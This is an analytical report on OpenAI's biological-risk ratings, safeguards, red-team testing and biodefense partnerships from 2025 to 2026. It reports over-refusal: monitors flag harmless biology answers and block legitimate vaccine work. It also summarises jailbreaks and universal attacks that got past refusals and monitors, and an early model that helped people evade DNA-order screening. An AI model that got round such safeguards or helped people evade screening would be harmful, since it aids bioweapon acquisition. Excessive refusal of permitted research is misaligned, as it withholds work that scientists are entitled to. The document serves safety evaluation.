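OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the model for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most. They thought an undergraduate would still need laboratory skills and critical judgment, and that the model's errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for someone with some experience.

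This does not fit the High label well, because OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives novices with a basic technical background, which describes an undergraduate better than a graduate student. OpenAI's threat model, its account of how someone might use the model to do harm, partly addresses this mismatch. It covers both novices and experts who want to make or modify known threats, although the definition of High does not mention experts.

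The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 was closer still. OpenAI published these average scores from SecureBio's tests, which SecureBio ran ten times on each model:

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Very hard biology questions | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

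Both models did far better than the experts, even though SecureBio gave each expert questions suited to their field. But GPT-5 was no better than o3 overall, and OpenAI had not treated o3 as High. If GPT-5's capabilities made the new safeguards necessary, o3 needed them too, so the tests cannot explain why OpenAI treated the two models differently.

### A quiz for novices

OpenAI did run one uplift study with novices on ChatGPT agent, but it was testing the safeguards. The participants had backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long questions, one about abrin, a plant toxin, and one about anthrax. They could use search engines for both quizzes and ChatGPT agent for only one. The version they used was close to the public product and had its safeguards on.

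| Quiz | Average without ChatGPT agent | Average with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

OpenAI decided in advance to look for a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations. It then tested whether the effect was bigger than that, and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values so close to 1 are fairly good evidence that the effect was smaller than OpenAI's benchmark.

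A smaller effect is still possible. OpenAI's margins of error imply that the true difference on the abrin quiz is between a loss of about 3 points and a gain of about 15. For anthrax, the range is from a loss of about 13 to a gain of about 11. Quiz scores are also a poor guide to laboratory work, as the trials at Los Alamos and Active Site showed.

More importantly, a poor result with the safeguards on cannot show whether the model itself is dangerous. The model may have contained little useful knowledge, or it may have contained a lot that the safeguards blocked. OpenAI used the study only to argue that novices could not piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking answers. That use is fair, but the study did not test whether the model reached the High threshold.

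### What the label switched on

OpenAI and outside specialists worked out how someone might acquire, modify and use a known respiratory virus, and at which steps a failure would stop them. They concluded that an attacker would have to question the model repeatedly for weeks or months. This gives OpenAI time to notice, and much of the system depends on having that time.

OpenAI also sorted biological content into three groups, as it later did with cybersecurity requests. The first is weaponisation, which has no legitimate use. The second, high-risk dual use, is detailed help with designing, growing or spreading a biological agent that copies itself, and it includes much work on vaccines. The third, low-risk dual use, is general explanation.

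The main safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were these:

- Training: the models refuse all help with weaponisation and never give detailed, practical help with high-risk dual-use work.
- Monitoring: a fast monitor and a slower reasoning monitor, arranged as in cybersecurity, decide whether the user may see an answer about biology.
- Account enforcement: OpenAI bans people who seek help with a biological threat, tries to stop them from coming back under other names, and may report extreme cases to the police.
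- Repair: a team fixes weaknesses that come to light after release.
- Security: access controls and monitoring protect the model's files from theft.

GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High in biology that OpenAI offered through its API, which developers use to build it into their own products. OpenAI may not know who a developer's customers are, so it created an identifier that developers can attach to each customer. OpenAI can then block one customer without cutting off the others.

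GPT-5 can give a "safe completion" instead of a flat refusal, answering a question in general terms but leaving out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI relied heavily on outsiders to attack these defences. The results below cover biological safeguards only.

| Testers | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red teamers with relevant PhDs | ChatGPT agent | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds; OpenAI fixed each problem or decided that the content was allowed |
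| FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three weaknesses, each of which got past some of the defences |
| UK AISI | Early versions of ChatGPT agent | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks, all since patched |
| 19 red teamers with biology PhDs | GPT-5 through the API | About 380 hours | 46 reports, of which three contained practically useful information |
| Participants on Gray Swan's testing platform | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports |
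| FAR.AI | GPT-5 through the API | 80 hours | One possible way past the monitors, with much worse answers |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | Not given | Several ways past the model's refusals, one of which got past every layer |

Many of the successes in the table got past only the model's own training. OpenAI's monitor would have blocked the three useful answers that the biologists obtained and 58 of the 60 Gray Swan examples that OpenAI reviewed. The other two were harmless answers that had been scored incorrectly.

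UK AISI's results are more worrying, but its testers had an advantage over real attackers. OpenAI showed them confidential material, including its content rules and the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also expected that anyone developing the same attack in public would trigger many warnings and lose their account before finishing. It gave CAISI early access to both models as well, but did not single out any of CAISI's findings.

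OpenAI also used the testers to rehearse enforcement. It sent two days of their conversations through its normal review process, and its staff found and banned the accounts of every tester who had been active.

OpenAI continued the search after release with a bounty for universal jailbreaks, open to researchers it had invited or whose applications it had accepted. On tests with hard cases, the reasoning monitor missed about 16 percent of the answers it should have caught. If an attacker needed ten such answers and each had an independent 16 percent chance of slipping through, the chance of getting all ten would be about one in 80 million. This calculation doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, which can make the monitor fail every time. OpenAI therefore made preventing universal jailbreaks its main concern.

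### The case for acting before proof

OpenAI has not laid out its precautionary argument as a formal proof, but it seems to run like this:

1. Nobody can test the High threshold directly, and OpenAI regards its indirect tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.
2. Leaving a dangerous model unprotected would cost far more than putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one.
3. So OpenAI should apply the safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

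Both premises are plausible. Researchers can get closer to a direct test than OpenAI did in 2025, but a trial with novices takes months, and by the time it ends the company may have replaced the model. But the conclusion does not quite follow from the premises, because it also depends on how likely the danger is and how burdensome the safeguards are.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being High, and a High model without safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If the attack would do $500 billion of damage, the expected loss from an unprotected High model is $500 million a year. Safeguards that prevent half of that loss are worth $250 million a year on a model that is certainly High, and $25 million a year on one with a 10 percent chance of being High. If they cost $10 million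 a year, including the time they waste for legitimate users, OpenAI should apply them.

On these figures, the safeguards pay for themselves whenever the chance that the model is High exceeds 4 percent. This break-even point moves a great deal if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Expected yearly benefit | Break-even chance that the model is High |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $25 million | 4% |
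| An attack is ten times less likely | $2.5 million | 40% |
| The safeguards cost $100 million, because they slow down medical research | $25 million | 40% |
| Four-fifths of the attackers whom the safeguards would stop use a rival's unprotected model instead | $5 million | 20% |

"We cannot rule it out" is a much lower standard than any of these. OpenAI's tests could hardly distinguish a 1 percent chance of High from zero, but on the first set of assumptions, safeguards for a model with a 1 percent chance would cost four times what they saved. OpenAI therefore needs a positive reason to think the chance is substantial. For ChatGPT agent, its reason was that models already close to the threshold had kept improving. This argument is reasonable, though it relies more on judgment than on any score in the system card.

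The scenario in the last row is a real possibility. xAI's Grok 4 scored about as well as GPT-5 on several of SecureBio's tests. Safeguards on one company's model are less effective if an attacker can get similar help elsewhere.

The decision about GPT-5 has to be weighed differently, because OpenAI mainly wanted to be ready for more dangerous models. Training monitors, hiring reviewers and finding weaknesses all take time, and a company that waits for proof may have to rush them. This reasoning could justify safeguards even on a model that OpenAI knew to be harmless, if a dangerous one was coming soon, so the model's own test scores would hardly matter.

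### What would take the label off?

Under this argument, OpenAI can apply the label but has no obvious way to remove it. Weak test results would not be enough, because OpenAI treats them as a lower bound on what a model can do. The trial of 153 novices was too small to rule out a dangerous effect, and the results of a larger trial would probably come too late.

OpenAI does not appear to have said what result would persuade it to lower a model's rating from High. Without a numerical threshold for "meaningful" help, OpenAI would still have to decide whether the effect was large enough, even after a perfect experiment.

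Permanently labeling models as highly capable may be harmless if their capabilities only rise. It is more of a problem if the safeguards block a lot of useful research, because nobody could show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

The same reasoning is also harder to apply at the Critical level, where a false alarm could halt development, not just add monitoring and frustrate some scientists. OpenAI still took the precautionary view of Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026.

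### Praise and its limits

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without waiting for definitive evidence, and for publishing so much about its tests. She wanted other developers to do the same, but thought the real test would be how the protections worked in practice. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would notice an attack.

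Within weeks of ChatGPT agent's release, UK AISI got past every layer of safeguards in tests of GPT-5. OpenAI learned of the weakness from these friendly testers and was fixing it when it published the system card. This doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a real attacker who found a weakness first.

AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project on AI companies' safety practices, has pointed out that safety now depends on the safeguards. Before July 2025, OpenAI could argue that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous in this way. Once it treated a model as High, it had to argue that its safeguards would work even if the model was that capable. That claim is harder to support, because the safeguards have to withstand people who are trying to break them and may learn from each failure.

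OpenAI gave much more evidence for its defences against misuse than for its defences against model theft. The outside testers in the table all worked on misuse. On theft, the two system cards have short, nearly identical passages that list kinds of protection but report no tests. Yet someone who stole a model's files could use the model without being monitored or banned by OpenAI, and could retrain it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI has good reason to keep the details of its security secret, but it could still have had an outside auditor check the controls and publish a verdict, as it did with misuse.

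### Who pays for false alarms?

The burden of caution falls mainly on biologists. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block harmless work, and considered excessive refusals more likely than dangerous leaks. On hard cases, about 35 of every 100 answers that the reasoning monitor flagged were acceptable. The expert red teamers, who all had relevant PhDs, reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed too cautious in a safe conversation about biology. That number is notable because they were looking for cases in which it wasn't cautious enough.

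The rule against detailed help with high-risk dual-use work does more harm than these mistakes. It applies to someone developing a vaccine even when the monitor works perfectly. OpenAI's remedy is trusted access, which leaves the problem of deciding who qualifies.

Later evidence suggests that the models rarely refuse clearly harmless questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, answered 99 percent of safe biology prompts. It refused only 66 percent of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90 percent, so on that test it was too permissive. But the result for safe prompts does not cover the dual-use questions that professional biologists are most likely to ask.

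### Is the danger real at all?

Some of OpenAI's own evidence supports doubts that chatbots matter much to bioterrorism. The experts thought inexperienced users would still lack laboratory skills, and the model made errors that could waste months. Few people want to make a biological weapon, and those who do face many obstacles besides a lack of information. If the model removes only one obstacle, the chance of an attack may barely change. In that case, shown in the second row of the table of invented numbers, OpenAI would need to be 40 percent sure that a model was High before the safeguards were worthwhile.

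The doubts are reasonable, but they apply best to the models of 2025. Wrong advice was one of the main obstacles in the trial of 153 novices, and newer models give less of it. The experts were also most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice, who could try again after a failure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, so even a small increase in the chance of success could justify fairly expensive protection.

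Sceptics have a better case against the word "High", which sounds like a finding of danger, than against the safeguards.

### From "cannot rule out" to "met our threshold"

OpenAI has kept the High rating for its leading models through 2026, though its wording has varied.

| Date | Model | Biology rating |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High; no definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Treated as High; no definitive evidence |
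| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Test results met the threshold for High but not for Critical |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High |

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life-science research, in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). It offers the models to organisations it has approved. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "met our threshold for High capability", a much firmer statement than it made in 2025. This still refers to tests of the model, and OpenAI had not shown that novices could use it to make a biological threat. A month later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went back to "treating" models as High, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest of the three.

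GPT-Rosalind-6 followed in October. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes the older tests of laboratory troubleshooting, along with tests of whether the model can predict how proteins function and how coronaviruses enter cells. The model is presumably rated High in biology too, since its predecessor was and the addendum describes biological safeguards. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported High biology ratings for both GPT-6.2 models.

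### Has the evidence caught up?

Written tests now provide much stronger evidence for High. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on a virology test on which GPT-5 had scored 41 percent and the expert baseline is about 22 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The newer score leaves out questions the model refused, so the two are not perfectly comparable, but a 20-point gap is too large to dismiss. SecureBio saw no sudden jump from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the newer model did worse on two of the other tests. Capabilities have risen gradually, much as OpenAI expected when it argued that small steps add up.

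Models have also improved at work beyond answering questions. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers that describe them. The rebuilt tools reached 78 to 107 percent of the originals' performance. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its models attach to their intended targets, for five targets.

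None of this directly tests whether a model helps a novice do more in a laboratory, which is what the High threshold covers. The results are more relevant to the Critical threshold, which concerns what a model can do for experts or on its own. OpenAI's tests have also moved toward Critical. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the newer evaluations. In one, the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, it has to invent new methods in computational biology, because OpenAI thinks scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee. In a third, from Sequitur Research, it tries to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI describes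 all three as exploratory.

The safeguards also need to be tested again with every model. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biological monitors switched off, the model refused only 2 percent of requests for help evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Earlier models had refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards still blocked every request, and after SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the monitors. The model was no more capable at this task than its predecessor, so testing only capability would have missed the fault.

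## What came of the 2025 biodefense summit?

On June 18, 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI announced a biodefense summit for July. It invited selected government researchers and nongovernmental organisations to discuss dual-use risks, share progress and explore how its models could speed up research. OpenAI wanted closer partnerships with the United States and allied governments, and it wanted to learn how AI could support biodefense, including work on countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines.

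The summit took place, but little else about it is public. OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of participants, an agenda, any conclusions or any commitments. The fullest outside account seems to be one sentence by Teran, in the article that praised OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent. She wrote that the participants explored biodefense uses of the models, with "some exploration" of ways to reduce dual-use risks. OpenAI's announcement had put those risks first. Her sentence is weak evidence that the meeting spent more time on uses than on dangers.

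OpenAI has not credited the summit with much either. When it launched a biodefense programme in May 2026, it listed its earlier work with outsiders, including Los Alamos, CAISI and UK AISI, but did not mention the summit there or in the action plan it published the following week. Nothing public connects the later programmes to the summit, though conversations there in July 2025 may have influenced them.

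The June announcement gives more detail about OpenAI's plans. OpenAI was working on rules for giving vetted institutions "maximally helpful" models, and said it would be "actively involved" in helping biosecurity start-ups. It also argued that government and business should strengthen defences outside AI models, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, though it worded this as a belief rather than a promise.

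### GPT-Rosalind and its customers

Vetted institutions got their model, GPT-Rosalind, ten months later. It was named after the chemist Rosalind Franklin. By then, OpenAI's public models had High ratings in biology, so they did not give detailed help with a good deal of legitimate research. OpenAI meant GPT-Rosalind for the people this affected.

OpenAI requires applicant organisations to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and keep the model in a secure environment where only approved people can use it. The first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the research nonprofit Allen Institute, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. OpenAI started with American companies and opened the scheme worldwide in June, when the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk joined. Published prices took effect on October 5. In *Bringing GPT-Rosalind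 to academic research labs*, published ten days later, OpenAI announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories.

Vetted users do not get a much more capable model than everyone else. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* compared the June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, with GPT-5.5, the general model on which OpenAI had built it:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
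| Predicting how changes to a real lab procedure affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Long analyses in genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% |

For biodefense, the gap may be smaller still. OpenAI did not train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). As OpenAI expected, the model did worse on tests of virology and of knowledge relevant to biological threats than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses roughly ten times as much computing.

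The larger difference, as in cybersecurity, is that vetted users get a model that refuses less. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated questions about biology, although it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI has since split that permission into two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work" and requires a further review. Only a limited set of organisations in the Research tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

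Under both tiers, organisations may use the models only for internal work and may not build them into products for outside customers. That could be a problem for biodefense, where some companies, for example, screen DNA orders on behalf of other laboratories. OpenAI may have separate terms for such companies, but it has not published them.

### What the biodefense partners plan to do

Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI launched on May 29, 2026, has one branch for developers and another for governments. Developers get free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API and help launching their products. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites proposals on modelling epidemics, watching for outbreaks, developing countermeasures and slowing the spread of disease without drugs. Universities, nonprofits, companies and government-affiliated teams anywhere can apply if their project has a clear public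 benefit.

OpenAI promised access to selected American and allied government bodies but did not mention sponsorship, so it is unclear who pays. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, described this part of the programme as early access to the model for federal agencies.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes these partners' plans:

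| Partner | What it is | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | US government laboratory | Combine AI, supercomputer simulation and laboratory tests to design and assess countermeasures |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | University research centre that works for the US government | Build GPT-Rosalind into a protein-engineering platform, to screen altered enzymes faster for therapies, countermeasures and the study of new threats |
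| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | International partnership that funds vaccines | Speed up vaccine development, including for the Ebola outbreak of 2026 |
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Developer of screening systems | Test GPT-Rosalind in software that analyses DNA orders and writes threat assessments |

CEPI's work is part of its 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The Applied Physics Laboratory's study of new threats is dual use, because knowing what a new pathogen can do also helps attackers.

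These were all plans for work that had barely begun, and neither Gary Abel of Fourth Eon nor Shankar Sundaram of Livermore reported any benefit yet. Abel, Fourth Eon's chief scientist, was "excited to test" the model. Sundaram said his laboratory was examining how AI could help scientists interpret data and pick better candidates, and that this "may help" biodefense.

### Valthos and Red Queen Bio

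OpenAI began backing biosecurity companies within months of the summit. Valthos, whose software aims to detect biological threats in real time, raised $30 million in late October 2025, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI's Strategic Investments in Biodefense*. OpenAI's venture fund, the OpenAI Startup Fund, was among the investors.

Red Queen Bio followed on November 13 with a $15 million seed round. TechInformed reported that OpenAI led the round, joined by Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures. The founders had spun the company out of the biotechnology firm HelixNano. They planned to use leading AI models and automated laboratories to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and develop countermeasures in advance. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio, confirmed the sum and OpenAI's role.

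OpenAI's share of either total does not appear to be public. The money also differs from a grant because an investor owns part of the company and hopes to profit. OpenAI was open about the hope of profit in June 2025, when it predicted that safety and security would "pencil out for investors". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, makes separate grants.

Private investment suits some defences better than others. A company can sell threat detection to governments or screening software to DNA suppliers. A vaccine against a disease that may never appear is much harder to make money from, and governments have usually had to pay for those. Red Queen Bio plans to prepare countermeasures in advance, so it will probably need government customers, however good its models are.

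### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by checking who the customer is and comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. This comparison may miss a dangerous sequence that someone has redesigned to look unfamiliar but do the same thing. Fourth Eon tries to solve this by predicting what a sequence does, which an AI model might help with.

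Screening helps against attackers using any AI model or none, but only if suppliers do it. In June 2025, OpenAI wanted to strengthen screening by building on a recent American executive order. A month later, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* argued that society was moving too slowly on such measures.

OpenAI's most visible step since then came in June 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed an open letter to Congress with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. They urged the government to screen purchases and sales of synthetic materials that someone could use to make a biological weapon (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The letter is useful because companies that lobby hard against some regulation were asking for this rule. But the rule would put little burden on the signatories, since DNA suppliers would do most of the screening.

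OpenAI also has to stop its own models from helping people evade the checks. SecureBio found this problem in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then fixed it. Sponsoring Fourth Eon does more for screening if OpenAI's public models do not teach people to evade it.

### An action plan without targets

On June 4, 2026, the week after it launched Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a wider five-part plan that includes the programme. The last column of this table lists possible ways an outsider could tell whether each part had worked.

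| Part | What OpenAI promises | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Expand access for government teams, national laboratories, universities, companies and nonprofits | Count the organisations that OpenAI approves and rejects, and ask what they achieved |
| Medical countermeasures | Focus on projects in which experts can validate the model's output | Compare how long candidates take to reach testing with similar earlier projects |
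| Early warning | Support systems that look for unusual signals in genetic, medical, farming and environmental data | Compare detection times and false alarms with those of existing systems |
| Diagnostics, preparedness and response | Support work on tests, emergency planning, cleaner air and protective equipment | Run the same emergency exercise with and without AI |
| Measurement | Evaluate risks and benefits, and share "high-level findings" | See whether OpenAI publishes results, including disappointing ones |

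OpenAI set no budget, deadline or numerical target for any of these, so although an outsider can check whether a programme exists and who has joined it, they cannot say that OpenAI has fallen short. Much of the plan depends on governments. OpenAI wants them to pay for testing facilities, support manufacturing and turn successful pilots into lasting programmes. If an outbreak goes badly, it will be hard to say whether OpenAI failed to deliver a useful tool or a health agency failed to use it.

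The plan is more specific about which projects OpenAI prefers. They should be clearly defensive or in the public interest, small enough to evaluate, and subject to expert review and real-world testing. OpenAI also ruled out dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. This limit is useful because some researchers have defended such experiments as preparation for future pandemics.

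OpenAI wrote that policymakers need evidence that can "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress". That is a good standard, but OpenAI will choose what to publish, and it made an exception for information hazards, which are findings that could help someone do harm. A real danger might justify keeping a result secret, but outsiders would then be unable to tell if the work had failed.

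### Has anyone measured a benefit?

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor its partners appear to have published a measured defensive result, such as an outbreak that a health agency spotted sooner, a dangerous DNA order that older software would have missed, or a vaccine candidate that reached testing faster.

OpenAI has published scores on research tasks. In one test, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences and compared GPT-Rosalind with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten attempts beat more than 95 percent of those scores at predicting what a sequence would do, and about 84 percent at designing new sequences. Using the best of ten favours the model unless the experts had as many tries. The test is good evidence that GPT-Rosalind can help with the early stages of designing a treatment. OpenAI's laboratory tests of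 proteins designed by its GPT-6 models are also relevant, because a protein that attaches to its target is a possible starting point for a drug, though most such starting points never become drugs.

Six months is a short time in biology, so the lack of results is not surprising. Trail of Bits could publish counts after the first week of Patch the Planet because an engineer can find a software flaw, write a fix and test it within days. CEPI and Livermore have to grow biological material, which takes longer. An early result is most likely to come from screening, because Fourth Eon could run old and new software on the same set of harmless test orders and report how many each one caught.

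### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

OpenAI's largest commitment in biology so far came on October 24, 2026, when the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. It will start with two jobs: detecting new biological threats earlier, and speeding up work on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives these contributions:

| Contributor | Contribution |
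|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in credits for computing and models, plus access under Rosalind Biodefense to the strongest models that suit the work |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to provide" access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI and biology company | Access to its biology models, and expertise |

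The government's headline figure was "up to £300mn", but Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash. Two-thirds of the total is therefore computing, access and support, which are hard to value for the same reasons as OpenAI's credits for cyber defenders.

The mix matters more in biology because, as OpenAI noted in its action plan, "biology is physical" and progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. Credits can pay for an AI model to suggest a thousand possible vaccine ingredients, but scientists still have to make and test them. Unless donors add more, the government's £100 million has to cover the scientists, the equipment and every experiment. The lab could end up with more AI than it can use, much as Patch the Planet found flaws faster than engineers could fix them.

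The lab will be an independent nonprofit that works with the UK Health Security Agency, the government's animal health agency and its defence laboratory. Much about it was unsettled at launch:

- its director, site and start date
- the period that the £100 million of public money has to cover
- the members of its scientific advisory committee
- who will own its discoveries, and how much of its work it will publish
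- how the companies will value their credits, and what happens when these run out

The £100 million comes to about £33 million a year over three years, but only £10 million a year over ten. The government also hoped for philanthropic money, and it announced the lab as part of an AI security package of more than £600 million.

The lab has models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps Google DeepMind, so it can compare suppliers and switch between them more easily than most of OpenAI's partners can. It could also produce the measured results that are missing so far, if its funders ask for them.

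### Does a head start help in biology?

OpenAI wants trusted partners to build strong defences before less responsible people can use similar AI for harm. This argument is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity in one respect, because vaccine platforms and warning systems also work against natural outbreaks, which makes them useful even if terrorists never use AI. CEPI was dealing with an Ebola outbreak when it joined.

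The argument is worse in another respect, because biological defences are slow. OpenAI itself says a new drug in the United States takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from choosing a biological target to approval. GPT-Rosalind is currently most useful at the start of that process. If it halved a design stage that took one year out of ten, the drug would arrive only six months sooner. Emergency vaccines can arrive much faster, but they still need trials and factories. A head start of a few months could therefore be of little use to a drug developer, even if it helped a screening company a lot.

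The partners also may not have had much of a head start. When vetted biologists got GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI's general model scored only a few points lower on the company's own tests. OpenAI was relying more on safeguards than on a delay to keep the public from using those capabilities for harm.

#### Selling both the hazard and the defence

OpenAI makes models that worry biosecurity experts and also provides tools and money to defend against them. Tech Times' *OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Opens GPT-Rosalind to Vetted Partners* (2026) noted that Altman joined the warning to Congress about AI and bioweapons days after the programme began. As OpenAI's models become more alarming, governments will increasingly want what it offers to defenders.

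OpenAI is responsible for its own decisions about when to release a model and with what safeguards, even though it can fairly say that pandemics existed before AI and that rivals would build similar models if it stopped. More than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Such controls would reduce the danger by limiting what the models can do, which a subsidy for defenders does not.

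#### Partners with a stake

The word "partner" covers several relationships. Amgen and Moderna are customers, Fourth Eon gets free access, and OpenAI partly owns Red Queen Bio. Work done under a commercial tie can still be useful, since a drug company that pays for GPT-Rosalind has a good reason to find out whether it works. But evidence about OpenAI's models is less convincing when it comes from someone with a stake in OpenAI's success. Red Queen Bio did the laboratory work for OpenAI's test of GPT-5 on molecular cloning in the same year that OpenAI led its funding round. OpenAI was careful about the limits of that result, but a laboratory with no such tie would have provided more convincing evidence.

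The British government now has mixed roles too. UK AISI tries to break OpenAI's safeguards and reports what it finds, while the government's new lab will depend partly on OpenAI's credits. Making the lab an independent nonprofit should help keep these roles separate, as long as the value of the credits doesn't affect the testing.

#### When vetting fails

Vetting users matters more for GPT-Rosalind because OpenAI removed some of the protection that would apply if vetting failed. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI called trusted access the "primary safeguard" and did not use the automatic monitors that block dangerous answers from its widely available models. It can still detect misuse, investigate and withdraw access, but only after the user has received the answer.

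OpenAI checks an applicant's mission, intended use, governance and ability to control access. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. The customer is then largely responsible for choosing its users, limiting what they can do and watching for insiders. This kind of vetting is better at keeping out fake companies than at finding a dangerous employee of a real one. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

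Vetting still greatly reduces the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI approves 500 organisations with 40 users each, and that one person in 100,000 would misuse the model. The chance that at least one of the 20,000 users would misuse it is about 18 percent. At the same rate, about 9,000 of the more than 900 million people who were using OpenAI's products each week in June 2026 would do so.

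An 18 percent chance is low compared with the alternative but well short of the standard OpenAI set before the summit. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient in this field and that the company needed something like "near perfection", according to *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025). The Discovery tier's stricter monitoring adds some protection for everyday users, but the Research tier has the most capable model and looser monitoring.

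In July 2025, Teran asked what vetting would give qualified researchers access while keeping security strong. OpenAI has since explained its criteria, but it does not appear to have published how many applicants it has turned down, how often it has withdrawn access, or whether anyone has tried to get GPT-Rosalind under false pretences.

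## Did the risk categories cause these partnerships?

OpenAI's risk categories probably did not lead to its earliest outside programme, but they had more influence on the form and timing of later ones, especially those that give vetted users a less restricted model. The largest programmes are in biology and cybersecurity, which are both tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework. This overlap could also have arisen because governments wanted help with the same two risks, OpenAI had products to sell in both fields, and its staff worried about both risks before the framework existed.

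### Concerns that came first

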